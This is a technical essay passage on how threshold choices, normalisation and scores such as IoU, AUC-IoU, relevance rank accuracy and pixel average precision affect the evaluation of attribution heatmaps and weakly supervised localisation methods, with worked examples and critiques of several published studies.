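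One way to binarize a heatmap is to keep the highest-valued pixels that together hold a set share of the total attribution. Moayeri and colleagues used 75% for a separate score they call saliency recall. This rule keeps more pixels when the heatmap is more diffuse, which is useful if a diffuse heatmap means diffuse evidence. But weak attribution across a large background can greatly lower the IoU. Suppose an object covers 10% of the image with attributions of 0.9, and the background has 0.1 everywhere. The object holds only half the total, so the rule adds half the background as well, and the IoU is 10/55, or 0.18. A threshold at half the maximum would have selected exactly the object. Moayeri and colleagues also noticed that their recall score seemed to favour images with small masks.

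**A tuned threshold.** Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, tried cutoffs based on the value, on the share of total attribution and on a multiple of the map's mean, and tuned each on held-out images. This leaks a little information from those images' masks and assumes that the same number suits the test images. Choe and colleagues go further and openly report the score for every method at whichever single threshold works best on the test images themselves. Some earlier authors had tuned on the test set less formally, and the threshold in one paper came from "observing a few qualitative results".

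### Relevance rank accuracy

Arras and colleagues defined a score that looks different from IoU but contains the same information as the top-K rule. Let K be the number of pixels in the mask G, and let P be the K pixels with the highest attribution. Relevance rank accuracy is the part of P that lies in the mask:

r = |P ∩ G| / K

Both sets have K pixels and they share rK of them, so their union has 2K − rK. Therefore

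IoU = rK / (2K − rK) = r / (2 − r)

On the grid, the top four pixels are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Three are in the mask, so the rank accuracy r is 0.75 and IoU = 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. Precision, recall and Dice all equal r because the selected pixels and the mask are the same size. A rank accuracy of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of 0.33, and a rank accuracy of 0.67 to an IoU of about 0.5. Two papers may therefore have equally good heatmaps even if one reports a rank accuracy of 0.67 and the other an IoU of 0.5.

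This conversion, like the one between Dice and IoU, is exact only for single images. Applied to an average, it gives an IoU that is too low unless r is the same on every image.

Rank accuracy binarises the heatmap by choosing the top K pixels, and r reaches 1 only if those pixels are exactly the mask. Arras and colleagues therefore seem too generous in presenting it as a score that needs no binarised heatmap and no close match to the object's surface. It is more forgiving than a fixed threshold, because a mask pixel with a tiny attribution still counts if it ranks above the background. It also resists outliers, as they point out. The outlier of 4.5 in the corner of the grid reduced the IoU at half the maximum to zero, but r is still 0.75.

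### When pixels tie

The published definition puts the top K pixels in strictly decreasing order, which assumes no two are equal, but real heatmaps have many ties. Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, copying a grid cell across a thousand neighbouring pixels gives them all the same value, and saving a heatmap as an ordinary greyscale picture leaves only 256 levels for 50,000 pixels.

Ties matter when they fall at the cutoff. Suppose a heatmap gives 1 to two of the grid's four mask pixels and 0 to everything else. The top four must include two of the fourteen zeros, and the heatmap gives no basis for choosing which. If both are in the mask, r = 1. If neither is, r = 0.5 and the IoU is 0.33. Choosing at random gives an average r of 0.57. Sorting software often breaks ties by position in the array, so the score then depends on where the object is in the picture.

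If a heatmap is strictly binary, its top-K map is undefined unless the number of ones equals K. The method of Bhalla and colleagues rounds its explanations to zeros and ones, so they used the values before rounding for a test that removes pixels in order of importance. Where no such values exist, an evaluator can report the average score over random tie-breaks, or compare the binary map with the mask directly and accept that their sizes differ.

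If fewer than 25% of the pixels are positive and the rest are zero, the cutoff for the top 25% is zero, so a percentile rule that keeps every pixel at or above the cutoff keeps the whole image. Keeping only pixels above the cutoff avoids this. The choice also changes results when only a few pixels tie at the cutoff. The grid has two pixels at its median of 0.2, so the median rule keeps seven pixels if it uses "above" and nine if it uses "at or above".

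### Boxes drawn from heatmaps

Many datasets mark objects with boxes instead of outlines. Wang and Farrahi compare the binary map with the filled box directly, but this penalises good heatmaps of round objects. A circle fills 79% of its box, so a heatmap that matches it perfectly has an IoU of 0.79. Alternatively, the evaluator can turn the heatmap into a box too, by binarising it, keeping the largest connected component (group of touching pixels) and drawing the tightest rectangle around it. The score is then the IoU of the two boxes, and 0.5 or more usually counts as a success.

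*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* uses this method. *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations* (2021) draws a single box around all pixels above the threshold, without splitting them into components. The two versions fail in different ways. In the table, the object is a 20 × 20 pixel square in the middle of a 100 × 100 pixel image.

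| Highlighted pixels | IoU of pixels | Box around largest component | Box around all pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole object and one pixel in the corner of the image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| The object except for a gap two pixels wide down the middle | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Only the top and left edges of the object, one pixel thick | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row is the most worrying because a heatmap that misses 90% of the object gets a perfect score under both versions.

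The score also depends on which pixels count as touching. At a threshold of 0.5, five pixels of the small grid pass. If only pixels that share a side count as touching, the largest component has three pixels and its box matches the mask exactly, so the IoU is 1. If diagonal neighbours count too, all five pixels form one component, its box covers nine pixels, and the IoU is 4/9, or about 0.44.

Choe and colleagues used the largest component in the first version of their benchmark but later dropped it because it assumes that the object is large. They now draw a box around every component and keep the one that best matches the annotation. This works better for small objects, but it uses the annotation to choose which box to score, and a heatmap that breaks into many pieces has more chances of a match.

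The cutoff for success is a second binarisation, which treats IoUs of 0.51 and 1.0 as equal. Choe and colleagues soften it by averaging the success rates at cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They also object to the older practice of counting a box only if the network names the right class, because a more accurate classifier then scores higher with identical heatmaps. *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations* still follows that practice. Even with Choe and colleagues' version, a high score is easy to get on ImageNet, where objects tend to be large and central. CAM gets 62.4%, and a round blob in the middle of every image, drawn without using the image or the network, gets 48.9%.

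## Checking how far the score depends on the threshold

On the sixteen-pixel grid, the same heatmap's IoU ranged from 0.44 to 0.75 across common threshold rules. Changing the threshold can also change how explanation methods rank, because some methods' scores fall much more than others as the threshold rises.

### Seven methods on skin lesions

The clearest test is in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025). Aksoy trained a ResNet-18 network to tell melanomas from other skin lesions. The network classified 91.75% of test images correctly but detected only 60% of the melanomas. Aksoy used seven methods to make heatmaps for 500 test images, rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, and computed its IoU with the outline of the lesion at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

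Four of the methods are versions of Integrated Gradients, and a fifth is Grad-CAM. The other two work with regions of the image. XRAI adds up the Integrated Gradients attributions within each segment and ranks the segments. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels ("superpixels"), hides random sets of them, and fits a linear model to the changes in the network's output.

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | AUC-IoU |
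|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Blur IG | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Guided IG | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Vanilla IG | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its IoU is 0.1565 at all three thresholds, so it moves up the ranking only because the other methods' scores fall. Between 0.3 and 0.7, XRAI loses 47% of its IoU and vanilla Integrated Gradients loses 78%.

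A threshold between 0 and 1 has no effect on a map that contains only zeros and ones, so the LIME maps were almost certainly binary already. Aksoy attributes the constant score to LIME's superpixels, but superpixels alone can't explain it, because if they had different weights, a higher threshold would remove the weaker ones. The standard LIME software can return a binary mask of the few superpixels with the highest weights, which would produce this result. The number of superpixels in such a mask is also a threshold, and it stayed the same while Aksoy varied the threshold for the other six methods.

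### The area under the IoU curve

Aksoy's remedy is AUC-IoU, the area under the curve of IoU plotted against the threshold:

AUC-IoU = ∫ IoU(τ) dτ, from τ = 0.05 to τ = 0.95

XRAI ranks first on this score and LIME second, with a gap far too large to be chance. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are statistically indistinguishable, as are Blur and Guided Integrated Gradients.

The integral covers an interval of length 0.9, and Aksoy doesn't divide by that length. A perfect map therefore scores 0.9 instead of 1, and LIME's constant IoU becomes 0.9 × 0.1565 = 0.1409. This doesn't change the ranking by AUC-IoU, but it affects Aksoy's comparisons between AUC-IoU and IoU at single thresholds. LIME's AUC-IoU appears to be 10% below its IoU at every threshold, and Aksoy reports the difference as statistically significant, although the test compares each score with nine tenths of itself. Dividing by 0.9 removes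 this difference and changes Grad-CAM's difference at a threshold of 0.5 from −9.5% to +0.6%.

The paper's most striking claim, that the choice of threshold can alter rankings by "over 200 percentage points", comes from the same comparison. Aksoy computes

relative difference = (AUC-IoU − IoU(τ)) / IoU(τ)

For vanilla Integrated Gradients this is −32.9% at a threshold of 0.3 and +202.7% at 0.7, a swing of 235.6 points. The second figure is so large because the IoU in the denominator is only 0.02. The IoU itself fell by 7 points, from 9% to 2%. Vanilla Integrated Gradients has the largest swing, yet it ranks last at all three thresholds. LIME moves from fourth to first with a swing of zero.

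Aksoy also divided the lesions by size. Small ones cover up to about 7% of the image and large ones at least 14%.

| Method | Small lesions | Medium lesions | Large lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.106 | 0.160 | 0.254 |
| Blur IG | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.096 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.083 | 0.106 | 0.149 |
| Guided IG | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.121 |
| LIME | 0.061 | 0.139 | 0.194 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.171 |
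| Vanilla IG | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

LIME ranks second overall but fifth on small lesions. Aksoy writes that XRAI substantially outperformed every alternative on small lesions. But its lead over Blur Integrated Gradients there is only 0.010, and the standard error of XRAI's mean on those 133 images is about 0.008.

Aksoy also emphasizes Grad-CAM's 269% improvement from small lesions to large ones. Some of that improvement occurs because larger targets are easier to overlap. A random 20% of the pixels has an IoU of about 0.04 with a lesion that covers 5% of the image, and 0.11 with one that covers 20%. Blur Integrated Gradients scores the same on small and large lesions, so relative to random selection it gets worse as lesions grow.

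Aksoy acknowledges that the study covers one network and one dataset. It is still good evidence that the choice of a single threshold can determine a ranking, although the main number it reports measures something else.

### The gains over CAM

Researchers in object localisation had run into the same problem several years earlier. Class activation maps tend to highlight the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head, so later methods trained networks to use more of the object. Hide-and-Seek and CutMix alter the training images, while ACoL, SPG and ADL alter the network. Many of the papers on these methods drew boxes at a fixed threshold, usually 0.2, and reported steady progress. The share of images with both the right class and a good box rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a benchmark of bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

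A fixed threshold can exaggerate such progress. A method that flattens the heatmap pushes more pixels over 0.2 and produces a larger box, which may fit the object better even if the pixels' ranking is unchanged. Choe and colleagues show this with a photograph of a duck. Hide-and-Seek and ACoL spread the attribution over more of the body than CAM did, but the boxes were about equally good when each map was cut at its own best threshold.

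They therefore compared all six methods again, using scores that don't fix the threshold in advance. For datasets with boxes, they define

BoxAcc(τ, δ) = share of images whose predicted box at threshold τ has an IoU of at least δ with the annotated box

MaxBoxAcc(δ) = the highest BoxAcc(τ, δ) over all τ

The same τ applies to every image in the dataset. MaxBoxAcc originally used δ = 0.5. MaxBoxAccV2 averages results for δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and each can use a different τ. Kim and colleagues found that the best τ for δ = 0.7 is usually lower than for the other two, so there may be no single threshold that achieves the reported average.

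For datasets with masks, Choe and colleagues use pixel average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve that results from lowering the threshold step by step:

PxAP = Σ precision(τₗ) × [recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁)]

Precision and recall here pool the pixels of all images in a class, and the final score is the average over classes.

They also gave each method the same supervision, whereas earlier authors had tuned their settings with differing amounts of box annotation. For each method, they tried 30 random settings per network and dataset and chose among them using the same small set of annotated images. The table gives CAM's score and how far each alternative is above or below it, averaged over three networks.

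| | ImageNet (boxes) | CUB birds (masks) | OpenImages (masks) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| CutMix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| SPG | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| ADL | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| ACoL | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| Centred Gaussian | −13.5 | −14.9 | −13.8 | −14.0 |

No later method beat CAM on average. The last row is the control mentioned earlier, a Gaussian spot that fades outwards from the middle of every image. It averages 50.5, so guessing that the object is in the middle is enough to get most of CAM's 64.5. The width of the spot doesn't affect these scores, since a wider spot produces the same discs at different thresholds. At a fixed threshold of 0.2, though, the disc has a radius of 1.8 standard deviations, so changing the width could raise the score.

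Choe and colleagues ran a similar check on blurred maps from gradient-based explanation methods. On OpenImages, Integrated Gradients scored 57.5 and plain gradients 54.8, compared with 46.7 for the Gaussian.

The exact result depends on the protocol. The first version of *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) put Hide-and-Seek 0.2 points and CutMix 0.1 points above CAM, with the Gaussian at 52.3. The later version used more annotated images for OpenImages, replaced the box score and evaluated each network at the end of training instead of at its best point. With max normalisation instead of min-max, CutMix is again ahead of CAM, this time by 0.2 points. All these leads are much smaller than the gains reported in the methods' original papers.

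It's harder to say how much of the original progress came from the threshold, because Choe and colleagues changed the threshold and the supervision together, standardised the training, and stopped requiring the network to name the right class. One pair of results on the birds keeps that requirement and gives a hint. With a ResNet50 network, the published scores were 49.4% for CAM and 54.8% for CutMix. In the new runs, CutMix scored almost the same, 54.5%, but CAM rose to 56.1%. CutMix's lead disappeared because the baseline improved, which could be due to a better threshold, better training settings or both.

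### Later comparisons

Kim and colleagues accept the conclusion for ImageNet and OpenImages but reject it for the birds. With max normalisation and the best thresholds, Hide-and-Seek scores 65.4% on the birds and CAM scores 62.4%. CutMix and ADL also score higher than CAM. They argue that a classifier of bird species has to concentrate on fine details, because all the images share the general features of a bird, so a method that spreads attention over the whole body has more room to improve the heatmap. In the max-normalised results of Choe and colleagues, CutMix and Hide-and-Seek also beat CAM on the bird masks, by 1.1 and 0.5 points.

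Newer methods have beaten CAM more clearly. *MinMaxCAM* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2021) retrains only the final layer of the network, with one penalty that discourages attribution on the background and another that encourages coverage of the object. It improved on CAM by 2.0 to 3.8 points of MaxBoxAccV2 on ImageNet, depending on the network, and by 1.9 to 4.4 points of pixel average precision on OpenImages. Neither metric fixes the threshold in advance, so these gains can't come from a lucky choice of threshold.

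*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger gaps. On the birds, the 2023 method SAT has a MaxBoxAcc of 92.1%, compared with 70.4% for CAM. On ImageNet, the scores are 70.1% and 64.1%. But SAT ran on a transformer and CAM on a ResNet50, so the gaps reflect both the method and the network. In the same table, the cutoff for a successful box can also change the ranking. On ImageNet, CAM is slightly ahead of Hide-and-Seek by MaxBoxAcc (64.1% against 63.8%) but behind it by average IoU (57.9% against 58.5%).

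These scores are still in use. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) reports both MaxBoxAccV2 and pixel average precision, and *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) reports MaxBoxAccV2.

In medical imaging, the threshold often gets less attention. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found that changing either the threshold or the rule for turning a binary map into a box shifted results by more than most reported differences between methods. On one network, the median CAM box was 5.9 times the size of the radiologist's box. Even a perfectly centred box of that size has an IoU of at most 1/5.9, or 0.17, with the radiologist's box.

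Qiu also used a stricter centred control that keeps the size of the model's box and changes only its position. CAM and Grad-CAM beat this control on only two to four of seven findings in one dataset, while radiologists beat it on four to seven. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position was enough to solve the task.

### What the remedies still depend on

The small grid shows how a single bad pixel affects the scores. As in the earlier example, the top right pixel, which is outside the mask, changes from 0 to an outlier. AUC-IoU here covers all thresholds from 0 to 1.

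| Score | No outlier | Outlier of −1, min-max | Outlier of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| AUC-IoU | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| IoU at the best threshold | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pixel average precision | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

AUC-IoU avoids the choice of a single threshold but still depends on normalisation. With the outlier of 4.5, all the other pixels lie in the bottom fifth of the range, and the IoU is zero over the remaining four fifths. AUC-IoU also gives flat maps higher scores. If the background is zero, AUC-IoU is 1 when all four mask pixels have a value of 1.0, but 0.70 when their values are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The graded map scores lower even if the model did rely most on the first pixel. This may have helped LIME in Aksoy's comparison, since a binary map's IoU stays the same as the threshold rises.

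Pixel average precision for a single image depends only on how the pixels rank by attribution, so an outlier of 0.95 would lower the score as much as one of 4.5. The score is therefore robust to extreme values, but it ignores how large the attributions are.

Pooling images makes the score depend on normalisation again, because pixels from different images are ranked together. Suppose one image has two object pixels at 1.0 and 0.4 and a background pixel at 0.1, and another has an object pixel at 1.0 and a background pixel at 0.5. Each image has a perfect average precision of 1, but the pooled score is 0.92, because the second image's background pixel ranks above the first image's 0.4 object pixel. The effect is noticeable on OpenImages, where Kim and colleagues measured CAM's pixel average precision as 61.4 with max normalisation, 60.0 with min-max, and 57.2 with division by the 90th percentile.

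Average precision also needs a baseline, because a random ordering of the pixels scores roughly the fraction of them inside the mask. A score of 0.5 is therefore poor when objects fill nearly half the image and very good when they fill 5%.

**Finding the best threshold over the dataset** requires masks or boxes. Murtaza and colleagues object that using them overstates how well a method would do on new photographs, which have no annotations. Their results suggest that the overstatement is small if some annotated images are available for tuning. For a CAM model chosen on annotated validation images of birds, taking the threshold from those images instead of the test images lowered accuracy only from 70.4% to 69.2%.

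Choosing the threshold with inaccurate boxes can lower the score sharply. Murtaza and colleagues also generated boxes automatically and used them to choose both the model and the threshold. Boxes from one generator, Selective Search, had an average IoU of only 40% with the real ones. The CAM model chosen with these boxes scored 61.2% when its threshold came from the test images, but 22.8% when the threshold came from the Selective Search boxes too.

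## What thresholding throws away

A better threshold can raise a heatmap's IoU, but the score at any single threshold still leaves out most of the heatmap's information. IoU at a threshold τ depends only on which pixels are at or above τ, so all heatmaps with the same set of such pixels get the same IoU. On the sixteen-pixel grid, five pixels pass at τ = 0.5. The IoU stays at 0.5 whatever values those five take from 0.5 to 1.0 and whatever values the other eleven take below 0.5.

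IoU also discards most of the information in the binary map, because it uses only the number of selected pixels inside the mask and the number outside it. Of the grid's 65,536 possible binary maps, 765 have an IoU of exactly 0.5. Some select half the object and nothing else, while others select the whole object and four background pixels.

Reporting IoU at several thresholds recovers some of the lost information. On small Pascal VOC objects, the new heatmap of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues has the highest IoU at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, but LayerCAM and HiResCAM score higher at 0.7, where only the area immediately around the peak is still selected. The three results suggest that the new heatmap's values fall steeply away from the peak, which IoU at a single threshold couldn't show.

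### The set, the order and the values

A score can use the attribution values, the order of all the pixels by attribution, or a single set of selected pixels. The values determine the order, and the order determines the top K pixels for every K, so each option contains the information in the ones after it.

| What the score uses | Changes to the heatmap that never affect it | Scores |
|---|---|---|
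| One set of pixels | Any that keep the same pixels selected | IoU, Dice, precision and recall at one threshold; relevance rank accuracy; pointing game |
| The order of the pixels | Any that keep the order, such as squaring non-negative values | Average precision, area under the ROC curve, IoU at the image's best threshold |
| The values | Multiplying the whole map by a constant, if the score normalises it first | Attribution share, AUC-IoU, soft IoU |

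The pointing game belongs in the first row because it checks a set of one pixel, the peak. Soft IoU compares values directly and needs no threshold.

The ROC curve plots recall against the fraction of outside pixels selected, as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a random mask pixel has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside the mask, with ties counting as half. The grid has 4 × 12 = 48 pairs of one mask pixel and one outside pixel. The mask pixel at 0.4 is lower than the outside pixels at 0.6 and 0.5. In the other 46 pairs the mask pixel is higher, so the area is 46/48, or about 0.96.

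Squaring the grid's values separates the levels.

| Score | Original values | Squared values |
|---|---|---|
| IoU at half the maximum | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| IoU of the top K pixels | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average precision | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| AUC-IoU, over thresholds from 0 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Attribution share | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Average precision and the area under the ROC curve remove the choice of threshold, but they still ignore the magnitude of the heatmap's values. IoU at half the maximum is arguably worse. Squaring the values changes the score because it changes which pixels pass the threshold, but the score still uses only that one set of pixels.

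Squaring a heatmap changes its AUC-IoU because the thresholds are evenly spaced. A pixel at 0.6 passes 12 of the 19 thresholds that Aksoy used, but squaring lowers it to 0.36, which passes only 7. On the grid, gains at some thresholds nearly cancel losses at others. The change is larger for a heatmap with a background of zero and mask pixels of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Squaring lowers its AUC-IoU from 0.70 to 0.54, while its average precision and ROC area stay at 1.

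A metric that ignores magnitude can give a poor heatmap a perfect score. In the earlier example of a small object at 0.9 on a background of 0.1, average precision and the ROC area are both 1, although half of the attribution lies outside the object.

The ROC area can be high even when the heatmap ranks some outside pixels above the object. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the object fills 100 of them at a value of 0.9, and a false hot spot fills another 100 at 1.0. Everything else is zero. Each object pixel has a higher value than 9,800 of the 9,900 outside pixels, so the ROC area is 0.99. Average precision is only 0.5, because half the pixels with values of at least 0.9 are outside the object.

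Researchers who predict where people look in photographs encountered this problem earlier, because ROC area was long their most common score. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) points out that this score uses only the rank order of a map's values. In its example, two maps have the same pattern, but one predicts that gaze will cluster tightly in the centre and the other predicts that it will spread out almost evenly. Both maps get the same ROC area, whichever prediction is right.

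*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) compares the ROC area with a score called NSS, which rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the values where people looked. A blob in the centre of every image has a ROC area of 0.78, and a map of one person's gaze has 0.80. Their NSS scores are much further apart, at 0.92 and 1.65. The ROC area was also becoming less able to separate the leading models on the benchmark, which the paper attributes to the metric's insensitivity to magnitude.

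### Letters and boxes

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, compared IoU with attribution share in their benchmark, SMERF, which uses networks that follow a known rule. They were concerned that a classifier might recognise a baseball bat from the hitter and the glove, in which case a faithful heatmap should highlight them and not the bat. In concurrent work, Zhou and colleagues built networks that depend on one altered feature, whereas SMERF also has rules that combine several objects.

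The images, called TextBox, are 64 × 64 pixels with a black background. Each can contain a white letter (A or B), a white square of 10 × 10 pixels and another of 4 × 4, all at random positions. With the letter as A, B or absent, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. A rule then assigns labels to the combinations. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar used seven rules:

- Two are simple. In one, the label depends only on whether the large square is present. In the other, it depends only on whether the letter is A or B.
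- Five are complex. One gives a positive label only if both squares are present. The other four are conditional. For example, if the large square is present, the label depends on whether the small one is there too, and otherwise it depends on the letter.

Each rule had its own convolutional network, trained on that rule and tested on new images of every combination the rule covers. Accuracy was at least 90% on each combination and usually close to 100%. Some combinations differ by only one object, so a network that relied on the wrong object would fail on some of them.

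In Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar's study, each image has primary objects, which decide its label, and sometimes secondary objects, which are visible but irrelevant to the label. To compute IoU, they averaged the heatmap over its colour channels, blurred it and kept the top K pixels, where K is the size of the primary objects in pixels. They also computed the share of attribution that fell on the primary objects and the share that fell on the secondary objects, with the rest falling on the background.

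A made-up heatmap illustrates the difference between IoU and attribution share. Every pixel of a primary object A has the value 1, every pixel of a secondary object B has 0.8, and the background has 0.001. A has 247 pixels, so the top 247 pixels are exactly A. The IoU is 1 for A and 0 for B, as if B had no attribution. The attribution shares are 0.75 for A and 0.24 for B.

These shares fit a B of 100 pixels, the size of the large square:

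share of A = 247 / (247 + 80 + 3.7) = 0.75

share of B = 80 / (247 + 80 + 3.7) = 0.24

The next table keeps those sizes and varies the value of B.

| Value of B | IoU with A | IoU with B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

IoU with A stays the same as B rises from 0.10 to 0.99, even though the heatmap changes a great deal. It then drops by more than half when B rises by another 0.02, which hardly changes the heatmap.

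Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar tested fifteen heatmap methods, counting variants. On the simple rules, most methods had a reasonable average, above 0.5, on both scores. The main exceptions were four gradient-based methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation.

As the number of objects in the images increased, the primary share fell and the secondary share rose, even though the rule hadn't changed, while IoU barely changed. The made-up heatmap suggests this is because an irrelevant object can gain a lot of attribution without outranking the relevant one.

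Part of the fall in the primary share probably comes from how the images are constructed. Methods that multiply by the pixel's own value, as Integrated Gradients does when its starting image is black, always give black pixels zero attribution. If the only white object is the relevant one, these methods give it all the attribution, whatever the network has learnt. The crowded images are therefore the better test. Attribution to an irrelevant object in them is mostly an error, but not always, because an extra letter could shift the network's score slightly without changing the label.

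Both scores got worse on the complex rules. The primary share fell for every method, and every method's average IoU with the primary objects was below 0.5. Only a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation kept its primary share above 0.5 on every combination of a complex rule, and only for the rule that needs both squares.

The secondary share rose, in some cases to nearly 0.5, so irrelevant objects had gained attribution, but IoU with those objects stayed low. One likely reason is that this IoU has a low upper limit when the object is much smaller than the top K. If K is 247 and the irrelevant object is the small square, IoU can't exceed 16/247, or about 0.06, even when all sixteen of the square's pixels are in the top K.

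For thirteen of the fifteen methods, the lowest primary share on one conditional rule came from images with the large square and the letter B but no small square. The ground truth for these images is debatable because it marks only the large square, while the network also has to detect that the small square is missing. But most of the methods gave more attribution to the letter, which is irrelevant in these images, so the missing square doesn't explain their low shares.

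IoU could detect that heatmaps do worse on complex rules. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar found the same decline with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16, and even lower attribution shares when they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Identifying which objects drew attribution away would have required the shares.

### Counting successes

Evaluations of object localisation often discard information a second time by counting a box as a success only if its IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5. Murtaza and colleagues object that boxes with IoUs of 0.499 and 0.01 both score zero.

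They reported the success rate and mean IoU for eight methods, five of which are in the table. SAT, SCM and TS-CAM use transformers, and NL-CCAM combines the activation maps of several classes.

| Method | Success rate, CUB birds | Mean IoU, CUB birds | Success rate, ImageNet | Mean IoU, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 92.1% | 73.7% | 70.1% | 62.8% |
| SCM | 91.6% | 70.3% | 61.8% | 54.6% |
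| TS-CAM | 90.2% | 69.8% | 66.8% | 59.5% |
| CAM | 70.4% | 56.7% | 64.1% | 57.9% |
| NL-CCAM | 65.6% | 54.8% | 60.6% | 55.0% |

The mean IoU of 73.7% leaves much more room for improvement on the bird benchmark than the success rate does. Success rate makes the benchmark look nearly solved, especially since SAT's developers had reported 98.45%. If both of SAT's figures in the table describe the same boxes, its successful boxes had an average IoU of between 0.76, if the failures only just missed the cut-off, and 0.80, if they missed the bird completely.

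On the bird images, all eight methods rank the same by mean IoU as by success rate, so the cut-off mainly affects how high they score. On ImageNet, the cut-off reverses the order of SCM and NL-CCAM, as well as that of CAM and Hide-and-Seek. Larger reversals are possible. With a cut-off of 0.5, a method whose boxes all have an IoU of 0.51 succeeds on every image, while another with 0.95 on half the images and 0.49 on the rest succeeds on only half, despite its mean IoU of 0.72.

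Averaging the success rates at IoU cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, as Choe and colleagues do, gives each box one of four grades instead of one of two. Murtaza and colleagues recommend reporting IoU without a cut-off. This removes only the second loss, because the box still comes from a thresholded heatmap. A cut-off can also discard information from a score that uses the heatmap's values. SMERF counts a heatmap as successful when its primary share is above 0.5, so shares of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

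### When the values don't matter

Many people who use attributions ignore the values, at least when they compare methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies. All but one said that values from different methods are not directly comparable. LIME, for example, returns the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP returns Shapley values. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Eighteen also carefully considered the order of those features.

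Krishna and colleagues measured agreement between two explanations as the fraction of their top k features they share. Replacing one explanation with the ground-truth mask gives the formula for relevance rank accuracy.

This is a good argument against comparing raw values between methods, but a weaker one against comparing values within a single heatmap, because some methods give those values a definite meaning. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the model's output for the image minus its output for a reference input, such as a blank image. Integrated Gradients has this property.

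Suppose the horse classifier's score is 4.6 higher for a photograph than for a blank image, and only the four horse pixels and two watermark pixels of the grid have any attribution. In one heatmap, each horse pixel has an attribution of 0.8 and each watermark pixel 0.7. In another, the values are 1.1 and 0.1. Both heatmaps add up to 4.6. Both also rank the horse pixels above the watermark pixels, so with the horse as the mask, each has an average precision of 1 and an IoU of 1 for the top four pixels. But the watermark accounts for 30% of the score increase in the first case and 4% in the second. A developer would want to fix the first classifier but might tolerate the second.

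The 30% still depends on the reference input. Grad-CAM and plain gradients don't have completeness, so a share of their attribution is harder to interpret. It describes how the heatmap distributes its values, but it isn't a share of the model's output.

Another reason to drop the values is that the choice of normalisation is arbitrary but affects the results, as Kim and colleagues found with class activation maps. Scores that use only the order of the pixels' values within each image avoid this problem.

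Work on eye movements suggests how much scale can matter. In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) compared six models that predict where people look. Seven scores ranked the models inconsistently on their original maps. The researchers then turned each model's output into a probability distribution and derived a separate map from it for each score. After this, the rankings agreed, and the same model came first on every score. The conversion also added a preference for the centre, and some maps needed blurring, so scale alone doesn't explain the agreement. Still, a map that highlights the right places can get a low score on a measure that uses values because its scale is wrong.

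Their remedy is hard to apply to attribution maps because different attribution methods compute different quantities, whereas the probability of looking at a pixel means the same thing whichever model predicts it.

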